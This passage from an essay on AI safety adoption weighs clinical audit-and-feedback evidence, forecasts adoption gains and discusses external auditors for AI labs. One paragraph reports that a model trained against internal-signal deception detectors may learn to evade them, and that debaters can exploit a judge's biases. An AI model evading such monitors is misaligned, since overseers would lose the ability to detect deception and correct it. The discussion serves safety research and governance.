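DellaVigna and colleagues, who reanalysed the data, report that only 37% of the invited mayors attended, so the gain across everyone invited was about 3.7 points (10 × 0.37). That is within the clinical range, and it is the best evidence that a few points is a sensible starting estimate for organisations too. But mayors had less reason to refuse than an AI company might, because the letters bring in money and no rival city gains an advantage while the mayor is setting them up.

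### Methods that work only if every step is done

A gain of a few points can be worth very little if a method has several steps and fails when any of them is missing. Suppose that a safety check has five steps, that staff complete each one 40% of the time, and that the steps are independent. They complete all five in only 1.0% of cases:

0.40⁵ = 0.010

Raising every step to 46.2% lifts full completion to 2.1%:

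0.462⁵ = 0.021

This doubles the rate of complete checks, but 98% of cases still don't get one. To complete all five steps even half the time, staff would have to do each one 87% of the time.

Assuming that teams complete each step independently is pessimistic. If the same careful teams do all five steps and other teams do none, full completion rises by the whole 6.2 points, from 40% to 46.2%. Labs probably fall between these two cases, since a team that skips one step because of a deadline is likely to skip others.

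Other methods work the opposite way, with any one of five checks being enough to catch a problem. If people do each check 40% of the time, independently of the others, they skip all five in 7.8% of cases (0.60⁵). At 46.2%, this falls to 4.5% (0.538⁵), a reduction of about two fifths. A small gain in adherence is therefore much more useful for layered defences, one of Gleave's examples of existing tools, than for a procedure that depends on its weakest step. The calculation assumes that each check would catch the problem if done, and that the checks do not share a blind spot.

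### Reasons to expect larger gains

Low baselines leave more room to improve. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the American government from 2023 onwards. The average score was 53% overall but 17% on protecting model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy.

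A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company may have good security that it prefers not to describe. Some of the 11 companies mostly do not develop models and may have few weights to protect. Low adherence helps only if promotion can remove the obstacle.

The small number of companies is another advantage. An outreach visitor has only minutes with each doctor, whereas someone with six companies to persuade could spend months on each and adapt the method to its systems. But many people already bring safety proposals to large AI companies. Li and colleagues found no effect from warning operators whom other groups had already warned, and another proposal may likewise have no effect on labs that have already heard the case and turned it down.

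Software may be the best reason for optimism, because a lab can build a test into the program its engineers use to train or release models, so that the test runs unless someone turns it off. AI also now writes much of the code at leading labs. One instruction to a coding system can apply to thousands of changes, and a busy week won't cause the system to overlook it, as it might a doctor. The system may still fail to follow the instruction, and a mistake in the instruction would spread just as widely. The company also still has to decide to adopt the default.

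### Reasons to expect smaller gains

Clinical guidelines usually recommend care that trials have shown to help patients, but the evidence for many AI safety methods is newer and more disputed. At the London workshop, Gleave cited detecting deception from a model's internal signals as an example of a usable tool. Stefan Heimersheim of Google DeepMind showed that a model trained against such detectors may learn to evade them.

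These positions are compatible, since a lab can use a detector to monitor a model without training against it. But engineers have to know the difference between the two uses, and a method that backfires when misused is harder to recommend widely. Speakers also reported mixed results on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a judge. One said that it can reduce cheating in training, and another that it can backfire when debaters exploit the judge's biases. Labs may be right to wait before adopting such methods, so low adoption doesn't always mean that persuasion has failed.

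Cost is another obstacle. A doctor who stops prescribing an unnecessary antibiotic spends nothing, while a lab that adopts the imagined 10% solution would pay for it in every training run. Many of the studies Deng and colleagues reviewed describe managers resisting safety and fairness work when it would cost money or delay a launch.

Competition makes safety methods harder to adopt, because a company that waits for a test to finish may lose customers to one that does not. The clinical trials involved no comparable pressure, since a doctor who follows a guideline on bladder infections does not usually lose patients to a doctor who ignores it. Start-ups, under pressure to survive, reported more difficulty than large companies in finding time for this work. But customers can also encourage this work, and in some of the studies teams put more effort into explaining their models once buyers asked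 for it.

I'm not sure which set of reasons is stronger, but I would give more weight to the reasons for optimism when a method is cheap and a lab can automate it. A gain of a few percentage points may be too much to expect for an expensive method that slows a release.

### Using the range of results in a forecast

The spread of the Cochrane outcomes is a better guide to the likely effect of a single campaign than the clinical mean of 6.2 points. About a quarter of the outcomes did not improve, and half improved by 2.7 points or less.

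Suppose a campaign is worth its cost only if it gains at least 5 points. It would probably fall short, because more than half of the outcomes were below 5 points, although the mean of 6.2 alone would suggest going ahead.

A forecast for an AI lab also has to allow for the ways labs differ from clinics. The weights below are invented to show the method.

| What happens | Probability | Average gain |
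|---|---|---|
| Staff respond much as clinicians do to feedback | 60% | 6.2 points |
| Cost or competition prevents any change | 25% | 0 points |
| The lab makes the method a default | 15% | 40 points |

The average forecast is 9.7 points:

0.60 × 6.2 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.15 × 40 = 9.7

The expected gain of 9.7 points is higher than the clinical mean, but there is a 40% chance of no gain (0.25 + 0.60 × 0.25) and a 55% chance of gaining 2.7 points or less. The possibility that the lab makes the method a default accounts for 6 of the 9.7 points. The forecaster would therefore learn more by finding out whether the lab is likely to build the method into its software than by refining the clinical average.

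Experts can easily miss the factor that matters most. Before the results of the city study were public, DellaVigna and colleagues asked 118 people, many of them researchers, to predict them. The average forecast for overall adoption was 32%, close to the actual 27%. But the forecasters expected adoption to be only 11 percentage points higher for existing messages than for new ones, when the actual difference was 55 points. Government workers did better but still expected a difference of only 22 points.

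### Choosing which methods to develop

A researcher who wants to reduce risk should consider how likely labs are to use a method as well as how well it works:

expected benefit = probability of adoption × benefit if adopted

A hypothetical method that would prevent 30% of some kind of accident but needs a new procedure could do less good than one that would prevent 10% by modifying a test labs already run. With the adoption rates from the city study, the expected reductions are 3.6% (0.12 × 30%) and 6.7% (0.67 × 10%). The new procedure would have to be more than 5.6 times as effective as the modified test (67 ÷ 12) to prevent more accidents. City letters are very different from AI training, so the ratio is only a rough indication, but researchers can easily ask early in a project whether a lab already has a routine that the method could join.

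At the London workshop, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind similarly told theoretical researchers that he thought their work has most influence when it takes account of computing costs and how hard a method is to implement. Deng and colleagues favour designing tools with the people who will use them, though consulting users made no clear difference to the effect of clinical decision support.

There are two objections to preferring methods that are easy to adopt. A lab might have developed an easy method itself a few months later, in which case the researcher has added little. And some risks may have no easy solution. If a test that is easy to adopt cannot detect the most dangerous behaviour, getting more labs to run it will not address that risk.

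It also helps to know whether a good method exists to promote. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)*, a comparison of companies' published safety policies, suggests that weak risk governance may be an adoption problem, which promotion could help with. Anthropic scored 49% on governance and OpenAI 35%, compared with 25% for Microsoft and 21% for Amazon, so lower-scoring companies have better practices to copy. Weak risk analysis may instead reflect a lack of mature methods, in which case more research is needed before promotion could help. The scores are based on what companies wrote down, so Microsoft or Amazon may govern these risks better than their documents suggest.

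Where a reliable method exists, building it into common software as the default avoids having to persuade each engineer to use it. The delayed treatments in the warfarin trial are a reason to let engineers override the default and to check how often their overrides were right.

### Requirements and outside auditors

A requirement can reach companies that persuasion does not. In several of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, staff won support for their work by pointing to existing or expected laws. But a company may do only the minimum, and staff in some studies feared that their work was already becoming a box-ticking exercise.

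In December 2026, six companies accepted deadlines that fall between persuasion and law. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with the White House to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety. By the same date, they are to announce how they will introduce controls that, among other things, keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, minimum internal standards for those controls are due, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

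The agreement avoids the problem of the 0.37 extra adopters because all six companies accepted the same terms together. This also reduces each company's fear of falling behind the other five, but not its fear of falling behind companies that did not sign. However, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges are voluntary and that no date is set for the auditors to finish.

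Five of the six companies had also signed the earlier White House commitments, for which the average score was 53%. Wang and colleagues criticised those commitments as vague and noted that nobody had created a way to monitor them. They recommended precise promises that the public can verify. The new deadlines are more precise and easier to verify, since anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. It will be harder to find out what the auditor may examine, who sees the findings and whether the company acts on them.

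Those details matter because an audit is itself a form of audit and feedback. If the auditor sends a private report to an engineering team with no time to act on it, the clinical trials give little reason to expect an improvement of more than a few points. A report to the board has a better chance of leading to changes, judging by the importance city staff gave to their leaders' priorities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) addresses what rigorous outside assessment of safety and security practices would involve. At the London workshop, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University proposed independent organisations that would verify whether AI systems meet safety standards, supported by liability law, insurance and government purchasing rules. Measures like these would give a company a financial reason to fix what an auditor finds, much as the mention of fines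 did for German website owners.
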